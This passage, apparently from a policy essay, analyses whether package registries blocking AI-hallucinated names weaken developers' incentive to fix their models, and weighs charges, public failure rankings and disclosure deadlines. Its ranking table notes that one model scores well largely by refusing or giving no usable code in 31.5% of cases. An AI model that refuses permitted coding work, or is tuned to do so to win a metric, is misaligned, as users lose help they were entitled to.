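The example assumes that the registry blocks the same proportion of harm with or without the fix. In practice, the two defences may overlap more or less than that. If the fix would have prevented everything the registry blocks, fixing the model prevents only another 10 units of harm, which is worth 3 to the developer. If the registry mostly blocks harm the fix would miss, fixing the model can still prevent up to 50 units, worth 15, and the developer still makes the fix.

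Banning the names that all the leading models produce is more likely to weaken the motive to fix the models than defending against mistakes in old documentation, because no new model can correct those mistakes.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyses this problem for any system whose reliability depends on several parties. Each party compares its own benefit from a working system with the cost of its own effort. The result depends on how the efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with a city's walls:

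- **Total effort:** The builders work on one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
- **Weakest link:** The wall is only as good as its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** There are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Reliability may depend on the sum of the parties' efforts ("total effort") or on the largest single effort ("best shot"). In both cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others rely on it, even if another party could do the work for less. Suppose a registry values a working system at 10 and pays 2 for each unit of effort, while a developer values it at 3 and pays 1. The registry's ratio is 5 and the developer's is 3, so the registry does everything, although the developer could do the same work for half the price.

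A single hallucinated package name is close to the best-shot case, because it's harmless if either the registry bans it or the model stops producing it. Leaked keys are closer to the weakest-link case. GitHub's report of a leaked key helps only if the company that issued the key revokes it, and the company can't do that until it knows about the leak, so more effort by either one gives the other more reason to act.

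Developers also usually act first, since they release a model before any registry sees the names it invents. Varian shows that a system is never more reliable when the parties act in turn than when they act at the same time, and it may be less reliable. A developer that cares more about reliability than the registry does may still leave the work undone, because it knows the registry will step in later. The registry could prevent this by convincing the developer that it won't step in, but PyPI's staff are unlikely to leave malware online to make a developer fix its model.

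### Two models of the AI supply chain

Economic models differ on whether outside defences weaken an AI company's motive to fix its model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

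A safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.95, which is below the current level. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.95. The product becomes slightly less safe, and the developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.95. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable rules for both companies avoid this problem.

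*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this effect. In Tsoy's model, several application makers compete with each other and bargain with the developer over the price of access. The developer doesn't bear the cost of accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer AI model because its customers will have fewer accidents. It may still invest too little in safety, since it receives only part of the benefit. Minimum safety standards increase investment whether they apply to the developer or its customers, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

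Neither model includes a registry. An application maker can insist on paying less for a model that invents package names, but PyPI has no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with. Its blocks could even weaken the application maker's demands on the developer, because customers who suffer fewer attacks have less reason to complain.

### How blocking could strengthen the motive

A ban can also put more pressure on the developer to fix the model. Once attackers can't register a name, researchers can publish it with a list of the models that wrongly generate it. People and agents will keep requesting the banned name, and the registry can count those requests.

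Such publicity would make it more costly for the developer to leave the model as it is. Suppose, in the invented example, that it raised the developer's share of the harm from 30 to 45 percent. With the registry blocking half, fixing the model would cost the developer 21, while doing nothing would cost 22.5. The developer would therefore fix the model, and the remaining harm would fall to 20.

Users of old, downloaded models need outside protection whatever the developer decides. Withholding a ban to pressure the developer would expose those users to attacks that the developer can no longer prevent.

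### What software vendors did under pressure

Software companies have faced a similar choice for decades. When a researcher privately reports a security flaw, the company decides how quickly to write a patch. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security website SecurityFocus to study how companies respond when a flaw becomes public. They estimated that public disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

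The closest precedent for a registry's blocks is the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors. Its owner, a security company now called TrendAI, also protects its customers before the vendor releases a patch. In 2024 that protection came more than 90 days before the patch on average, by the Zero Day Initiative's own figures. A vendor might feel less urgency to fix a flaw if somebody else is already blocking attacks on its product.

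The program originally set no deadline for fixes. By August 2010, about 120 of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed, some after three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. The program then announced that it would publish basic information about any flaw that a vendor hadn't fixed within six months.

*Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared flaws the program reported during an 87-day period that began about nine months before the announcement with flaws it reported during the 87 days after the announcement.

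| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Not fixed within six months | 29 (51.8%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| Average lifespan | 189 days | 122 days |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of late fixes halved, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 21 late cases in the second group, nine got a patch within another month. The fall in the average lifespan is less informative, because the program now announced some flaws before they had a patch and counted their lifespans as ending then. Those 12 announcements also had a real drawback, since they gave attackers information about flaws that users couldn't yet repair.

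The study had no control group. Google and the security company Rapid7 announced deadlines at about the same time, so the Zero Day Initiative's deadline may not explain the whole effect. The program later shortened its deadline to 120 days. Zero Day Initiative's *new disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* says this helped reduce the time vendors took, but gives no figures.

If the program's owner was already protecting its customers in 2010 as it does now, a deadline made vendors act faster even though outside protection continued. That's encouraging for registries, but it doesn't show whether the protection had slowed vendors down before the deadline, and no published study seems to have measured that directly. Such a study would have to compare how quickly vendors fix similar flaws with and without outside protection, in cases where they know which flaws are protected.

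### Has it happened with AI models?

Commercial models invented package names almost as often in Churilov's 2026 test as in the 2024 study. This is what one would expect if developers had left the problem to the registries.

But the registries had no program for blocking hallucinated names in those years. PyPI's existing rules happened to block many of the shared names, but PyPI revealed this only after Churilov had tested the models, so the models' developers could hardly have relied on it.

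One simpler explanation is that common tests reward guessing, so a developer may have had little reason to work on package names with or without a registry. Churilov suggests another, that developers may have gained nearly all they can from cleaning up the package names in their training data. The open model in Churilov's study also did far better than the average open model of 2024, although users of both relied on the same registries.

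The difference between programming languages is also weak evidence that outside defences reduce the motive to fix the model. In Churilov's study, models invented 4.4 to 6.0 percent of their Python packages and 1.7 to 2.9 percent of their JavaScript packages, and PyPI seems to block more of the shared names than npm does. Churilov offers a better explanation for the higher Python rate, which is that Python packages follow several naming styles and often have different names for installing and importing.

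Better evidence would start with a record of when a registry banned each name and when it told model developers. Researchers could then ask each new model the same questions. If developers were relying on the registry, models should keep inventing the banned names for longer than similar names that could still be registered.

A registry could make this a fair test by banning names in random order. That would leave some people unprotected for longer, so it would be acceptable only if staff couldn't check all the names at once anyway. The test would also be too small to detect modest effects. If a registry banned half of 104 names early and half late, and models normally dropped about half of them in the next version, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

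Even then, the test might miss the effect. Developers mostly train a model to avoid invented names in general, so a registry's bans might lead them to spend less on the whole problem without changing how they treat any particular name. Detecting this would require the developers' records of what they worked on and why. It would also help to know what share of the losses falls on a developer when its users install malware, because the argument depends heavily on that share. The companies' refusals to treat hallucinations as security flaws don't settle the question, since they could have refused even if no registry blocked anything.

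### Charging developers

Charging the developer for the harm the registry blocks could restore its motive to fix the model while keeping the registry in place. In the invented example, the registry blocks 50 units of harm if the developer does nothing and 20 if it fixes the model. A charge of 10 percent of the blocked harm would bring the developer's costs to 20 either way, and a higher charge would make the fix worthwhile. At 30 percent, the developer would face the same costs as if there were no registry.

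If a developer gives the PyPI registry the same amount whether or not it fixes its model, the gift adds equally to the cost of fixing it and the cost of leaving it alone, so it doesn't affect the choice. Donations such as Anthropic's can pay for a better defence, but they give the donor no extra reason to reduce its models' errors.

Varian's analysis supports charging Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider an amount equal to the costs that failures impose on everyone else. It also shows that if this money fully compensates another party for every failure, that party has no reason to prevent any. A registry paid for each blocked name would have the opposite problem, because it would profit from a longer list. A fixed budget from a common fund would avoid both problems.

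Charging developers is probably the hardest of the remedies to introduce, because it is difficult in practice to work out what each one owes. Even if a registry knew which model had suggested a name, it would be charging for harm that never happened, so it would have to estimate the amount.

### Publishing failure rates by model

Publishing each model's failure rate needs no bill and no new law, and some evidence from email suggests it could work. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized experiment on 7,919 US organizations whose networks might be sending spam, often without their knowledge. The researchers gave organizations reports comparing their spam with that of others in the same industry, and made some of the reports public. The public reports significantly reduced spam from the organizations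 that had been sending the most. In *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* (McCombs School of Business), Whinston, one of the researchers, calls for a government-backed body to monitor businesses and name the worst offenders.

AI developers may respond less, because few customers choose a model by how often it invents package names. The ranking also depends on what one counts:

| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned | Answers with an invented package |
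|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the models Churilov tested in the first column and the best in the second, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code in 31.5 percent of cases. A developer judged only by the second column could improve its score by making its model less helpful. A fair ranking would include both rates and the share of refusals. It would also need new questions each time, because otherwise developers could train their models on the test.

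### Returning blocked names to developers

A registry could also send developers the names it has blocked, which would make the fix cheaper. In the invented example, the developer stops fixing the model because the fix costs 12. If the list cut that to less than 9, the developer would keep fixing it even with the block in place.

The main risk is that a developer filters out only the listed names and leaves the rest of the problem unfixed. Researchers could check for this by testing the model on names the registry withheld.

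### Blocks with a time limit

Once a temporary block ended, the developer would face the full harm again. If the registry in the example blocked half the harm for only the first six months of the year, a fix in place from the start would prevent 45 units over the year. That is worth 13.5 to the developer, slightly more than the fix costs. If the block lasted more than eight months, the fix would cost more than it was worth to the developer.

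But when a block expired, a name that models may still recommend would become available to register, and the people harmed would include users of old models. The threat to let a block expire is also not very believable, because a registry that cared enough to ban a dangerous name would probably renew the ban.

The Zero Day Initiative's deadline, by contrast, ends the secrecy and leaves the protection in place. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, with extensions possible. If a vendor doesn't respond or can't reasonably explain the delay, the program publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk.

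A registry could do much the same with hallucinated names. It could permanently ban a name, report it to the developers the same day, and publish it after 120 days with a list of the current models that still generate it. Retraining a model might take longer than that, but filtering the name out of install commands shouldn't. The registry would also avoid the worst side effect of the 2010 deadline, because the ban would already prevent attackers from registering the name there.
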